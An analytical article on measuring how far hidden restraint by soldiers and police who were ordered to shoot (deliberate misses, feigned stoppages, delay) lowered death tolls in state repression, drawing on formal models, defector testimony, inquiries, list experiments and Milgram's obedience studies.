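# Estimating how much hidden non-compliance has reduced the lethality of repression

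## Hidden restraint by soldiers and police who are ordered to shoot

Hidden restraint, or covert non-compliance, occurs when a soldier or police officer appears to carry out an order to use lethal force but deliberately does less harm than the order requires. For example, a rifleman may fire over the heads of a crowd, or a captain may pretend the radio is dead until the crowd has gone home. Governments facing mass protest rely on soldiers and police to kill for them, and some of these people do not want to kill. Political scientists have written at length about troops who openly refuse orders or change sides, but they know far less about troops who only seem to obey. No one has directly measured how many lives hidden restraint has saved.

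The size of the effect matters for understanding the history of repression. Suppose, with invented figures, that troops fire on a demonstration and kill fifty people. If every soldier had carried out the order in full, the toll might have been sixty or five hundred. Private scruples hardly mattered if it would have been sixty, but if it would have been five hundred, they prevented nine-tenths of the deaths, perhaps without the soldiers' superiors ever knowing. A large effect would mean that human enforcers have limited state violence even in crackdowns where discipline seemed to hold. A government could then remove that limit by replacing them with automated enforcers, armed machines that apply force on command with no human who could decline at the moment of firing.

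### How shooters and officers hold back

The easiest way for a rifleman to avoid hitting anyone is to aim high. At fifty metres, two degrees of upward tilt raise the point of impact by about 1.7 metres, which carries a shot aimed at the chest over the head. An officer behind the line hears the same bang and finds the same empty cartridge case either way. A soldier can also fire into the ground in front of the crowd. Both methods can still kill, because a bullet fired high may hit someone on a balcony or a street away, and a bullet that strikes paving can ricochet.

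Other methods reduce the number of shots. Rifles jam, so a soldier can feign a stoppage by working the bolt and changing the magazine. He can also reload slowly. In a hypothetical example, a soldier who fires once every four seconds fires thirty rounds in two minutes. If he spends forty seconds on a feigned stoppage and takes twenty seconds longer than necessary to reload, he fires fifteen.

Officers can prevent more deaths than any single rifleman because they can delay a whole company until the crowd has left. *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups* (Brooks and Pion-Berlin 2022) catalogues the ways military leaders resist political ones. One of the most common terms for this is "slow rolling", which means delaying an order without rejecting it. Officers use up time by asking whether the order is legal or what exactly it means, or by requesting a detailed justification. In Argentina in 1987,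 troops sent to crush a mutiny at an army base slowed their approach to protest the order. A commander who loses radio contact, or says he has, can later claim that the order never reached him.

Delay does not inherently save lives. Brooks and Pion-Berlin recount that during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, military officials slowed the delivery of equipment for a United Nations effort by quibbling over the cost of transporting the vehicles. Delay counts as hidden restraint only when the delayed order was to use lethal force.

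### Four things that look the same from outside

Hidden restraint requires a decision to disobey orders and spare people. An observer can count shots and bodies but cannot see that decision, and at least four other causes produce the same counts.

Ordered warning shots are the clearest example of deliberate misses that are not disobedience. A platoon ordered to fire over a crowd fires high because it obeys, and a machine given the same order would do the same. Attributing those misses to the soldiers' consciences mistakes the government's policy for resistance to it. Poor marksmanship causes a similar error. Badly trained men miss moving people at a distance without meaning to, so a low number of hits per round fired does not prove that they missed deliberately.

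Fear is harder to separate from deliberate restraint. A frightened soldier may freeze, crouch behind a vehicle or fire without looking, even though he has not chosen to spare anyone, and he may not know afterwards why he did so. Fear can also raise the death toll. Pion-Berlin points out in *Military Dissent and Protest* that soldiers train to apply maximum force and are prone to overreact in heated moments by reaching for their firearms. A researcher who counts all panic as restraint could therefore conclude that fear reduced deaths when it actually increased them.

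The remaining case is restraint that commanders order. Pion-Berlin found that commanders in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru moved their troops to the rear and let the police take the front line, while the soldiers guarded roads and commercial areas. Some troops in Ecuador faced protesters unarmed. The army's caution there left eighty service members injured and allowed demonstrators to capture 255 troops. A private in Ecuador who stayed behind the police line was obeying his officers. Any disobedience was by the commanders toward the president, and whether it was hidden depends on what they told the president. The same restraint can therefore be hidden non-compliance by a general and full obedience by everyone under him, so an estimate has to state whose order it uses as the baseline. It also has to look at the police, because restraint by soldiers doesn't save lives if another force does the shooting.

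### The scale from obedience to defection

Hidden restraint falls between full obedience and open refusal, in which soldiers or police decline an order in a way their superiors can see. Defection goes further than open refusal and means openly ceasing to serve the government by leaving, standing aside as a unit or joining its opponents.

In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian openly refused to lead his troops to Tiananmen Square. Hundman and Parkinson (2019), in *Rogues, degenerates, and heroes*, cite reporting that his refusal fed the leaders' fear of a divided army and prompted party elders to mobilize a huge number of troops. Open refusal gives rulers a chance to respond. If Xu had marched but deliberately arrived late, the elders would have had less warning and perhaps less reason to bring in other troops.

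In some settings, soldiers commonly defect by standing aside. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas (2010), in *Civilian Praetorianism and Military Shirking During Constitutional Crises in Latin America*, examined thirteen crises since 1990 in which civilian oppositions tried to force out elected governments. In nine of them, the armed forces refused presidential orders to intervene and stayed in their barracks, often a few blocks from the presidential palace, while protesters fought the police. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas call this "shirking", a word that other scholars use for concealed slacking, but these troops refused openly.

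Disobedience varies along more than a single scale from obedience to defection. Nennstiel (2025), in *Interacting with Security Forces*, a review of research on disobedience, uses three dimensions: covert to overt, individual to collective, and passive to active. A whole platoon may aim high by unspoken agreement, which is covert and collective, whereas Xu's refusal was overt and individual. Disobedience can also become more overt over time. During a crackdown, a soldier who at first pretends that his weapon has jammed may later refuse aloud to fire. *The limits of socialization and the underproduction of military violence* (2017) follows Israeli soldiers during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, and describes how resistance to violence could emerge, grow and become more overt when soldiers held competing norms and had social support for their dissent.

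The obedient end of the scale is hard to define because orders are often vague. Inkstick Media's *Unmaking Modern Strategy* summarizes the work of the political scientist Eric Hundman, who divides disobedience into defiance, refinement of the order, grudging obedience and exit from the military. He stresses that subordinates first decide what an order means, then judge whether it is appropriate. If a president tells the army to end an uprising by any means, a colonel who ends it with few deaths has arguably done all that the president asked. This counts as hidden restraint only if the colonel understood the order to require more killing than he carried out.

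Many scholars have used coarser categories. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, give soldiers facing mass unrest three options: leave the regime's service or stay in barracks, fight against the regime, or remain loyal and use force to defend it. A soldier who deploys with his unit but shoots to miss would count as loyal. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated shirking, public criticism of the regime, withdrawal of support, desertion and side-switching. They found that nonviolent campaigns made the first three more likely, while desertion and side-switching were more likely during violent campaigns. A measure that combined all five would obscure these opposite patterns. Even with the finer categories, researchers can record shirking only if somebody noticed it.

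Some restraint falls outside the scale because nobody gave an order. In June 2020, President Donald Trump suggested deploying 10,000 active-duty troops against protests across the United States. His defense secretary, Mark Esper, publicly doubted the need, and the troops stayed where they were. Brooks and Pion-Berlin see no sign that Trump issued an order to use force that the military then defied. A deterred order is an order to shoot that leaders never give because they expect disobedience. Deterrence of this kind may save lives, but those lives should not be counted among the ones saved by shooters' restraint after receiving an order.

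### Why neither the ruler nor the researcher can see it

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent whose wishes differ from his own and whose effort he cannot watch. For example, a shopkeeper who finds his shop untouched in the morning does not know whether the night watchman he hired patrolled or slept.

Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas describe how scholars apply principal-agent theory to armies, with the ruler as the principal and the military as the agent. Soldiers know more than the ruler about what happens in the field, and they can withhold information that reflects badly on them. The ruler can offer rewards, send overseers and punish those he catches shirking. The political scientist Peter Feaver, cited by Hundman and Parkinson, argues that military agents work when civilians monitor them and shirk otherwise, but that they shirk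 less when they want what the ruler wants.

A ruler who orders a crackdown can see its result but not how hard his men tried to kill. Suppose, in another invented case, that forty riflemen are ordered to fire on a crowd in a square. Each fires ten rounds, eight people die and the crowd runs. This could happen if all forty were mediocre shots trying to kill, or if ten were determined to kill and thirty aimed at the rooftops. The ammunition count, the death toll and the empty square are consistent with both explanations. Assigning a probability to each with a formal model requires added assumptions about how well the men shoot. The ruler may not even ask which is true, since the crowd has left the square as he wanted.

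A soldier or police officer who misses on purpose is hard to punish because his superior must tell him apart from a comrade who missed by accident. Punishing everyone who misses would also punish loyal men with bad aim. The chain of command protects him too, since everyone from the sergeant to the colonel answers to a superior for the people below. A sergeant who notices his men shooting high has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would expose his own failure to control them.

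Researchers face the same uncertainty as the ruler, but later and with less access. Official files depend on reports by people with something to hide. Known cases are a poor sample because the soldiers who ended up before a tribunal were the ones who hid their restraint badly. Testimony is also biased, in a direction that can change when the ruler falls. While he holds power, soldiers will understate their restraint because admitting to a deliberate miss is dangerous. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas note that a new government may prosecute those who took part in repression. Soldiers who fear prosecution then have reason to say that they fired into the air.

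Scholars have already made errors of this sort. Brooks and Pion-Berlin explain that scholars assumed the Tunisian army had stayed loyal to President Ben Ali in 2011 because it did not openly defy an order to fire on protesters. In fact, the army limited itself to protecting infrastructure and performing its constitutional tasks, and resisted efforts to draw it into the repression. Restraint by a single soldier will be harder to detect than restraint by an entire army in a capital city.

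### What evidence there is

Some figures exist for the effect of open defection. Nennstiel cites a statistical analysis of eighty nonviolent campaigns, in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that major defections raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60 percent. Hidden restraint has no comparable figure, partly because scholars of civil-military relations have mostly studied generals and politicians. Martin (2021), in *Military-protester relations*, found that the field had not systematically examined encounters between troops and protesters, which is where hidden restraint takes place. Estimates therefore have to rest on indirect evidence about individual shooters, units and countries.

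Testimony, experiments and surveys provide the evidence closest to an individual's decision, but this evidence often concerns what people say they would do. In a survey of American troops reported by Minnesota Lawyer (2025), between a third and a half were willing to disobey orders such as shooting civilians or torturing prisoners. Some said they would confront their superiors directly, which would be open refusal, so the total cannot be used to estimate hidden restraint. The answers also varied with question order. Of the troops asked straight away about dropping a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who first had to think about the duty to disobey unlawful orders.

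Comparing units avoids relying on what soldiers say. If two companies receive the same order on the same day and face similar crowds, hidden restraint is one possible explanation for a large gap in the deaths they cause, alongside other causes that can look like restraint. Comparisons between countries cover many more crackdowns in much less detail. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that can help with such comparisons. They cannot observe individual soldiers, so hidden restraint can show up only as a death toll lower than the orders and weapons would lead one to expect.

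## Defining the effect and modelling the death toll

To say that a death toll was lower than expected, a researcher first has to say what toll to expect. The comparison used here is the full-obedience toll, the number of people who would have died had every shooter carried out the same order in full. The lethality reduction is the share of that number that hidden restraint prevented:

lethality reduction = 1 − (actual deaths ÷ full-obedience toll)

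For a crackdown that killed fifty people, the lethality reduction is 17 percent if full obedience would have killed sixty and 90 percent if it would have killed five hundred. The figure is negative if restraint led to more deaths than obedience would have.

The actual toll and the full-obedience toll differ only in the shooters' deliberate restraint. The order, the crowd, the weapons and the number of troops are the same in both. Bad aim, fear and ordered warning shots don't count as deliberate restraint, so they affect both tolls. Each crackdown happens only once, so no one can observe the full-obedience toll, and researchers have to calculate it from a model or infer it from similar events.

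### A simple model

The simplest model multiplies four quantities:

deaths = shooters × rounds fired by each × hits per round × deaths per hit

In an invented example, 100 soldiers fire 10 rounds each. One round in twenty hits somebody (0.05 hits per round), and a quarter of the people hit die (0.25 deaths per hit). The 1,000 rounds hit 50 people and kill 12.5. The death toll is an average over many identical crackdowns, so it need not be a whole number.

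If a share q of the shooters do no harm, perhaps because they fire over the crowd, the original toll is multiplied by (1 − q). With q = 0.3, the other 70 soldiers do all the killing, the toll falls to 8.75 and the lethality reduction is 30 percent. In this version of the model, the lethality reduction always equals q, but the number of lives saved also depends on the other quantities. Restraint saves 3.75 lives in the example, but it would save only 0.75 if one round in a hundred hit somebody.

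A researcher who knows the actual toll and q can calculate the full-obedience toll by dividing the actual deaths by (1 − q). The result is very sensitive to q when q is large. If fifty people died, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the full-obedience toll from about 56 to about 63, while raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 250 to 500.

If one in 200 of the rounds that the 30 reluctant soldiers fire high still hits somebody, those soldiers cause about 0.4 deaths, and the lethality reduction drops from 30 to 27 percent.

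Differences in skill can matter much more. Suppose the 30 soldiers who aim high are the unit's best shots and would have hit somebody with one round in ten. They would have caused 30 of the 50 hits, so their restraint prevents 60 percent of the deaths. If they were such poor shots that they would have missed anyway, their restraint prevents almost none.

The lethality reduction also depends on whose order is the baseline. Suppose a president orders ten rounds from each soldier, but a general secretly passes on an order for five, and 30 percent of the soldiers then hold back. On average, 4.4 people die. The full-obedience toll is 12.5 under the president's order and 6.25 under the general's, so the lethality reduction is 65 percent relative to the president's order and 30 percent relative to the general's.

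Chance limits what researchers can infer from a single death toll. If each round independently has the same small chance of killing someone, a fully obedient unit with an average toll of 12.5 will kill eight people or fewer about one time in eight. A toll of eight is therefore weak evidence of restraint, even for a researcher who knows exactly how many rounds the unit fired and how well it shoots.

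### What ends the firing

The model so far assumes that each soldier fires a fixed number of rounds whatever happens in front of him. In a real crackdown, the firing may stop because the crowd runs away or because an officer decides it has gone on long enough, and restraint can change how long either takes.

Suppose the crowd flees once it has heard 1,000 shots, whether they are aimed at people or over their heads. If 30 of the 100 soldiers aim high, they fire 300 of those shots without hurting anyone. The average toll is 8.75 deaths, and the lethality reduction is still 30 percent. Soldiers who feign jammed rifles would save nobody under this rule, because the other 70 would fire all 1,000 shots and kill 12.5 people on average.

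The result is different if the firing continues until a set number of people have been hit, for instance because the crowd runs only when it sees people fall. If that number is 50, the 70 willing soldiers fire about 14 rounds each instead of 10. They still hit 50 people, 12.5 of whom die, so the lethality reduction is zero even though three soldiers in ten held back. Extra firing that makes up for shooters who hold back is called compensation, and it can come from the same unit or another. Military planners have a related idea, "shoot-look-shoot", which means firing at a target until it is hit. *Probabilistic shoot-look-shoot combat models* deals with the expected number of hits when shots are also limited. Both limits can apply in a crackdown, since troops who are firing until enough people fall may run out of ammunition first.

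Restraint can also raise the toll. If people notice that shots are hitting nobody, they may stay or advance, which gives the soldiers who are shooting to kill more time to do so. The toll exceeds the full-obedience toll once the firing lasts more than 1 ÷ (1 − q) times as long. With q = 0.3, this threshold is 43 percent longer. If the firing lasts 50 percent longer, 13.1 people die, compared with 12.5 under full obedience. With q = 0.1, firing that lasts 11 percent longer cancels the benefit of restraint.

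*The Punisher's Dilemma* (de Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) models a similar response among protesters. In the model, a government concedes if enough citizens resist and otherwise represses those who do. Repression harms the government as well as its victims. Greater harm to the government makes it less willing to repress a large movement, which can encourage more people to join. The model deals with reluctance in the government rather than among its soldiers, but a crowd that sees soldiers miss might also conclude that its chances are better.

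Many crackdowns probably involve partial compensation. Let c be the share of the prevented deaths that compensation restores. The lethality reduction is then

q × (1 − c)

If the firing in the example lasts 20 percent longer, 10.5 people die. Restraint alone would have prevented 3.75 deaths, but the extra firing causes 1.75, so c is 0.47 and the lethality reduction is 16 percent. A researcher who knows q but not c can therefore give only lower and upper bounds on the reduction. If the reluctant soldiers are average shots and compensation is somewhere between none and complete, the reduction lies between zero and q. If restraint emboldened the crowd, the lower bound falls below zero.

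### Fixed orders, government responses and who wins

The lethality reduction is the share of deaths in a single crackdown that restraint prevented. It takes the government's order as fixed, even though the government may have considered its troops' unreliability when choosing that order.

The effect can also be measured against the number of people who would have died if the government had had reliable troops and had planned accordingly. Suppose a ruler learns that three soldiers in ten will hold back, and sends 143 soldiers instead of 100 to compensate. About 100 of them shoot to kill, and the toll returns to 12.5. Had all 143 obeyed, 17.9 people would have died, so restraint prevented 30 percent of the deaths that this order would have caused. But a ruler with reliable troops would have sent only 100 soldiers and killed the same 12.5 people, so restraint saved nobody once the government's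 response is included.

The government's response can also save lives, as when it doesn't order soldiers to shoot because it expects them to disobey. The effect after the government adjusts can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect with the order fixed. Historians need the fixed-order effect to work out what soldiers' scruples achieved on a particular day, but whether a government would kill more people with more obedient enforcers, human or mechanical, depends on the effect after adjustment.

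Restraint may also change whether the protesters or the government wins. This effect is a change in the probability of an outcome, and it cannot be converted into deaths without further evidence. Troops who aim high might clear a square as quickly as troops who aim at people, in which case restraint saves lives and the government still wins. A captain who arrives an hour late might let protesters seize a ministry and bring down the government, while just as many people die in fighting elsewhere. Chenoweth and Stephan's finding about major defections concerns who wins, so it does not show how many people the defections saved.

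### Formal models of unreliable agents

The multiplication above treats q and the order as given. Political scientists have built game-theoretic models in which the ruler and the agent each make choices while anticipating what the other will do. These models help explain why agents hold back and how rulers respond.

Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, a working paper, model a ruler and an agent who represents the army or the secret police. The ruler has wealth W and gives the agent a budget B. The agent spends an amount S on actual security and keeps the rest. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the agent's competence, and the ruler can observe neither α nor S. If the regime falls, the agent loses a fraction γ of what he has kept. He therefore chooses S to maximize

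(B − S) × (1 − γ + γαS)

The solution is S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero if that expression is negative. Even an agent who would lose everything with the regime (γ = 1) spends only half the budget on security, because spending it all would leave him nothing to protect.

The main result is that when the agent depends less on the ruler, the ruler spends more and gets less protection. In an invented example, W and α both equal 1. With γ = 1, the ruler's best budget is 0.5, the agent spends 0.25 on security and the regime survives with a probability of 25 percent. With γ = 0.8, the ruler raises the budget by a quarter, to 0.625, but the agent's security spending falls by a quarter, to about 0.19, and the probability of survival falls to about 19 percent. Greater wealth, by contrast, raises the budget, the actual spending and the regime's strength.

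Dragu and Gieczewski conclude that budgets and personnel numbers are poor measures of repressive capacity where corruption or low morale is a problem. One of their examples is the Stasi, the East German secret police, which was the largest such force in the world relative to population. In October 1989 its minister, Erich Mielke, ordered local offices to carry out planned mass arrests, and they ignored him. A researcher who derives the full-obedience toll from a force's size or budget may therefore expect far more deaths than the force could have caused, and then wrongly attribute the difference to mercy instead of theft and incompetence.

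The agent in this model wants money and has no objection to killing. Similarly, the security agents in *Preventive Repression*, another formal model, seek political influence or corrupt income. *Functionaries of Repression*, a working draft by Ritter and Tertytchnaya, comes closer to describing hidden restraint, because some of its agents would prefer not to repress and look for ways to conceal this.

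The model has two players, an autocratic regime and an official outside the security services, such as a regional governor. The regime wants no protest, while a disloyal official would like to allow some. The regime first chooses between a strict rule, which punishes the official for any protest, and a lenient rule, which tolerates a certain amount. Chance then determines whether there will be "ungovernable" protest, which the official cannot prevent. Competent officials know whether it is coming, but incompetent ones and the regime do not. The official then decides whether to repress, and the regime sees only how much protest takes place.

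Loyal officials always repress. Under the lenient rule, a competent disloyal official allows protest when no ungovernable protest is coming, because the regime cannot tell this protest from bad luck. When ungovernable protest is coming, the official represses, since any further protest would exceed the limit. The strict rule stops this defiance if the penalty is heavy enough, but it also requires the regime to punish loyal officials who were unlucky. A regime therefore tends to be lenient when it believes most officials are loyal or expects ungovernable protest in many places, which lets disloyal officials defy it more often.

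Ritter and Tertytchnaya tested the model on Russian governors, using data on official repression of the opposition group Team Navalny from January 2017 to March 2018 and on refusals of protest permits during three days of national protests in 2017. The results supported their account of when officials comply. The model concerns permits and other nonviolent measures, so it does not cover deaths, but its logic may still apply to shooters. A soldier who misses on purpose is safest among poor marksmen, because his sergeant expects misses. If the logic does apply, deliberate missing will be most common where it is hardest to distinguish from bad shooting.

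In the models discussed so far, the ruler responds with money or punishment, but in *Repressive agent defections* (Frugé 2019) the ruler responds with repression itself. A leader faces mobilized dissent and relies on an agent who can shirk the order, and both decide whether to repress. The main result is that leaders of every type have a reason to repress beyond stopping the protest, because repression distorts the leader's risk of removal and so deters the agent from defecting. The model produces hypotheses about how a leader's power and the threat of punishment affect the level of repression, which is not the same as the death toll, but the main result still matters for the effect after adjustment. If leaders order more violence because they doubt their troops, unreliable troops could raise the number of deaths even though each soldier who holds back lowers it. An estimate that treats the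 leader's orders as fixed would miss those extra deaths.

Rulers also decide what kind of army to have. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. Using an earlier model, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) found in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that strong external threats make armies more loyal, because a disloyal army would have to overthrow the government and then defeat the government's enemy. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds a form of disloyalty in which the army fails to stop an uprising. In his model, the ruler chooses how far to favour military competence over protection against coups, and the army can defend him, stage a coup or fail to stop an uprising.

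In Paine's model, rulers fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the ruler. A competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. Paine predicts loyalty and the choice of army, not deaths. But if the same reasoning holds for individual soldiers, q is not a fixed trait of a unit. Soldiers who would aim over the heads of a crowd demanding elections might shoot to kill when facing revolutionaries who planned to destroy the army, so a value of q from one crackdown may not apply to another.

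None of these models predicts the number of deaths, but one theory that does is in *Delegating Death* (DeMeritt 2015). It covers how a government decides to kill civilians, how the leader's order reaches the perpetrators, and how they carry it out. DeMeritt used it to study foreign military intervention and found that intervention in support of a government made it less likely to order civilians killed. Intervention against a government reduced the death toll when killing did occur. Perpetrators may have held back once a foreign army had arrived, perhaps because they feared punishment if the government lost. The toll may also have been lower because they were busy fighting that army and had fewer men and less time for killing civilians.

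## Finding out how many shooters held back

The model requires a value for q, the share of shooters who did no harm. Armies do not record it, so researchers have to reconstruct it from what shooters say about themselves, what other people saw and where the bullets went. All of this evidence is biased, and the same kind of source may overstate restraint in one crackdown and understate it in another.

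### Testimony from people who left

Soldiers who have fled can talk more freely than those still serving, because their former officers can no longer punish them directly. After protests against Syria's President Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011, some of the soldiers and intelligence agents sent to suppress them defected. Human Rights Watch interviewed 63 of these defectors for *By All Means Necessary!* (2011). All 63 said their commanders gave standing orders to stop the protests "by all means necessary". They took this to permit lethal force, especially since they had live ammunition instead of other means of crowd control. About half also reported direct orders to open fire on protesters or bystanders.

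These figures describe the orders, so a researcher cannot use them to calculate what share of shooters held back. Human Rights Watch mainly wanted to establish who was responsible for the killings. Marquardt and Momtaz (2011), in *Syrian Soldiers Ordered to 'Shoot and Kill' Protesters*, report that the organization named more than 70 commanders and officials.

Individual accounts give more detail on how soldiers responded. In July 2011, Human Rights Watch (2011) published accounts from an earlier set of twelve interviews. An intelligence agent in Homs described firing on a sit-in for more than half an hour, which left dozens of people dead or wounded. A conscript in the Presidential Guard said that when officers shouted "fire" about five metres from a crowd, he and his comrades ran to the demonstrators' side and threw them their weapons. A soldier in Daraa saw an officer shoot two men dead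 for refusing orders. The men in these examples obeyed, defected or refused openly, and none of the July accounts describes a soldier who shot to miss.

The December interviews include at least one such case. In Salon (2011), a conscript called Habib describes facing protesters in the town of Douma with his colonel and security agents standing right behind him. The colonel noticed that the man beside Habib, 21-year-old Yusuf Musa Krad, was shooting only into the air, and Krad died for disobeying. The case shows that a soldier secretly held back and that an officer at close range could detect it. The sample also leaves out men like Krad, since interviewers cannot reach those who died because their restraint was discovered.

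Defectors are a skewed sample even without such deaths. Suppose 300 of 1,000 soldiers shoot to miss and 700 shoot to kill. If 10 percent of those who shot to miss later flee, compared with 2 percent of the others, the defectors will be 30 men who held back and 14 who did not. A researcher who interviewed them all would estimate q at 68 percent instead of 30. The estimate can also be too low, because a man who can secretly miss does not have to choose between killing and leaving. If only 1 percent of those who shot to miss flee, and still 2 percent of the others, they make up 3 of the 17 defectors and the estimate falls to 18 percent.

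Researchers can look for this bias by comparing defectors with men who left for unrelated reasons, such as conscripts whose service ended. They can also ask each defector about the soldiers who stood beside him, which provides information about some who never left. Human Rights Watch interviewed its 63 defectors separately and reported only violations that several of them described in convincing detail. This protects against invented stories but does not make the defectors representative of the army.

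Fear of prosecution can also shape what defectors say. When Human Rights Watch released the July interviews, it warned that anyone who deliberately killed peaceful protesters would face prosecution. The agent who described firing on the sit-in in Homs was speaking against his own interest, so his account deserves more weight.

Defectors' testimony may be more useful for establishing what the order was. A sniper in Homs said that his commanders wanted a specific share of demonstrators dead, for example 15 to 20 in a crowd of 5,000, according to Arab News' *Syrian forces ordered to fire on protests*. Assad denied that there were any orders to kill. If the sniper was right, full obedience meant killing 15 to 20 people in such a crowd, and snipers who stopped there were obeying. A researcher who assumed they were ordered to kill as many people as possible would wrongly credit them with sparing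 hundreds.

### Inquiries, trials and disciplinary records

Courts and commissions of inquiry can compel witnesses to appear, cross-examine them and confront them with photographs, but a witness who fired may be punished for what he admits. At an inquiry in Guyana in 2012, a police officer named Todd said that he had fired at the ground and had not expected the shots to reach the crowd. Kaieteur News (2012) reported that he confidently gave a time for a photograph of his unit, then said he could not tell when it was taken. An officer might say he fired at the ground either because he meant to spare people or because he wanted to avoid blame.

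Witnesses may also understate their restraint. On Bloody Sunday, 30 January 1972, British soldiers shot dead thirteen people at a civil rights march in Derry, Northern Ireland. At the later Saville Inquiry, a soldier testified that a colleague, Private L, had fired a warning shot into the roof of a derelict building. The Irish Times' *Soldier 'broke rules by firing shot', Saville hears* reports that Private L denied firing into the air there. Army rules forbade warning shots under any circumstances, so he had a reason to deny a deliberate miss. Researchers therefore need to know what each witness feared when he testified.

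Statements from comrades can correct for a shooter's own interest in how his firing is described. The Irish magazine Hot Press quotes a soldier who said he did not fire on Bloody Sunday. He described colleagues firing 30 to 40 "very purposeful aimed shots" and moving their rifles from side to side as if following targets. He may have wanted to distance himself from the killings, but he had less reason to make his own platoon look worse.

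Civilians usually know more about where bullets landed than about where soldiers aimed. In testimony quoted in a judgment about Bloody Sunday (Judiciary NI, 2025), a man on the speakers' platform recalled 20 to 25 bullets passing over his head and hitting the wall behind him. Those high shots don't by themselves show that the soldiers were trying to spare people, and the man also recalled seeing soldiers take aim and fire.

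Even an official report may leave out the information needed to calculate q. CAIN, an archive on the Northern Ireland conflict, criticizes the first Bloody Sunday inquiry, led by Lord Widgery, for not analysing each shot by each soldier. Without that analysis, a researcher cannot separate shots aimed at people from deliberate misses.

Disciplinary records name only the men whom officers caught or suspected, so a researcher must estimate how many others escaped notice. If a regiment's files name six men for deliberately missing and its officers catch one offender in twenty, about 120 men held back. If officers catch one in five, the number is 30. A researcher cannot tell from the files alone which rate is right, and the men named may include poor shots whom officers wrongly accused. A sudden rise in cases after a strict commander arrives probably reflects better detection rather than more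 deliberate missing.

A second list of names can help estimate how many men held back without appearing in the files. Suppose the files name 12 men, comrades name 20 in interviews, and four appear on both lists. The comrades' list contains a third of the men in the files. If it also contains a third of everyone who held back, then 60 men held back in total. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that appearing on one list does not make a man more likely to appear on the other. Officers and comrades probably both notice the men who hide their deliberate misses badly, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

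### Surveys that hide individual answers

Anonymous surveys can reach soldiers who neither fled nor got caught. Researchers can run them during a crisis, as Sharan Grewal did with Algerian soldiers in 2019. But respondents may doubt that a survey is anonymous, and the American survey described earlier showed that the order of questions can change the answers.

A list experiment gives soldiers stronger protection. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One sees four harmless statements, such as "I have served abroad" and "I have repaired a vehicle". The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have missed on purpose when ordered to shoot at people". Each respondent reports only how many statements are true of him, not which ones. If the average is 1.9 for the short list and 2.2 for the long one, about 30 percent of respondents have missed on purpose.

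This protection makes the estimate less precise. If each group has 500 soldiers and answers vary by about one statement around the average, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 42 percent. Asking the same 1,000 soldiers directly would give a margin of about three points, but many of them might lie.

Asking a separate sample directly whether they missed on purpose shows how much soldiers conceal. If 10 percent admit to it and the list experiment gives an estimate of 30 percent, fear of exposure probably hides much of the restraint. A higher figure from the direct question would suggest that soldiers boast of mercy. Researchers can also test for careless answers by adding a statement that is true of nobody. If the list experiment gives an estimate of 8 percent for something impossible, it probably exaggerates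 the sensitive behaviour too. The harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person, because a soldier who answers that all five statements are true has admitted to missing on purpose.

Surveys of serving soldiers still miss those who have died, deserted or been dismissed. Asking soldiers what they would do also measures their intentions, and they may act differently when an officer is present.

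### Orders by telephone

Laboratory experiments can record what people do as well as what they say. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and Milgram counted a volunteer as fully obedient if he continued to the highest one.

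In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, the experimenter gave his first instructions in person, then left the room and gave the rest by telephone. *Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) reported that full obedience fell from 26 of 40 participants when the experimenter was present to 9 of 40 when he gave orders by telephone. Some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. A few assured him that they were raising the voltage while they repeatedly pressed the lowest switch.

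This closely resembles hidden restraint, and Milgram could detect it because he did not have to rely on the participants' own reports. The fall from 26 to 9 does not measure how many people secretly held back, because many of those who stopped short of the highest shock refused openly. But the experiment does show that some people will secretly do less harm than ordered when the person giving the order cannot see them.

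The experiment cannot supply a value of q for gunfire. Milgram's volunteers faced no court martial, no hostile crowd and no comrades who might be in danger if they held back. They chose how strong a shock to give one person, whereas a soldier can hide among dozens of others firing at the same time. But the experiment suggests checking whether soldiers in real crackdowns deliberately miss more often when they are far from an officer. Krad had a colonel right behind him, but a soldier around the corner might have fired into the air unnoticed.

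### Bullet marks, video and sound

Physical evidence can expose false statements about who fired. In May 1970, police fired on students at Jackson State College in Mississippi, killing two people. City policemen told the mayor and the FBI that they had not fired, and replaced their ammunition before the mayor inspected their guns. The New York Review of Books reported that the state highway patrol had kept some of the city police's spent cartridge cases. The FBI traced them, and at least three city policemen then admitted shooting. A researcher who had relied on their denials would have counted them as having done no harm.

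Bullet marks can also help distinguish deliberate misses from bad aim. A poor marksman who aims at people will send roughly as many shots too low as too high, while one who aims over their heads will leave nearly all his marks high. A shot aimed at a person's chest fifty metres away would have to stray upward by about three degrees to hit a wall at a height of four metres, which is a large error for a trained soldier with a rifle at his shoulder. A cluster of such marks suggests that someone meant to miss, although he may have been firing warning shots under orders.

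A count of bullet marks on walls can understate deliberate missing, because bullets fired into the sky or soft ground may leave nothing for investigators to find. The count can also overstate it, because recoil can lift a rifle's muzzle during rapid fire and make accidental high shots look deliberate. Investigators can check for this by having soldiers fire the same weapon at the same speed on a range and measuring how far their shots rise.

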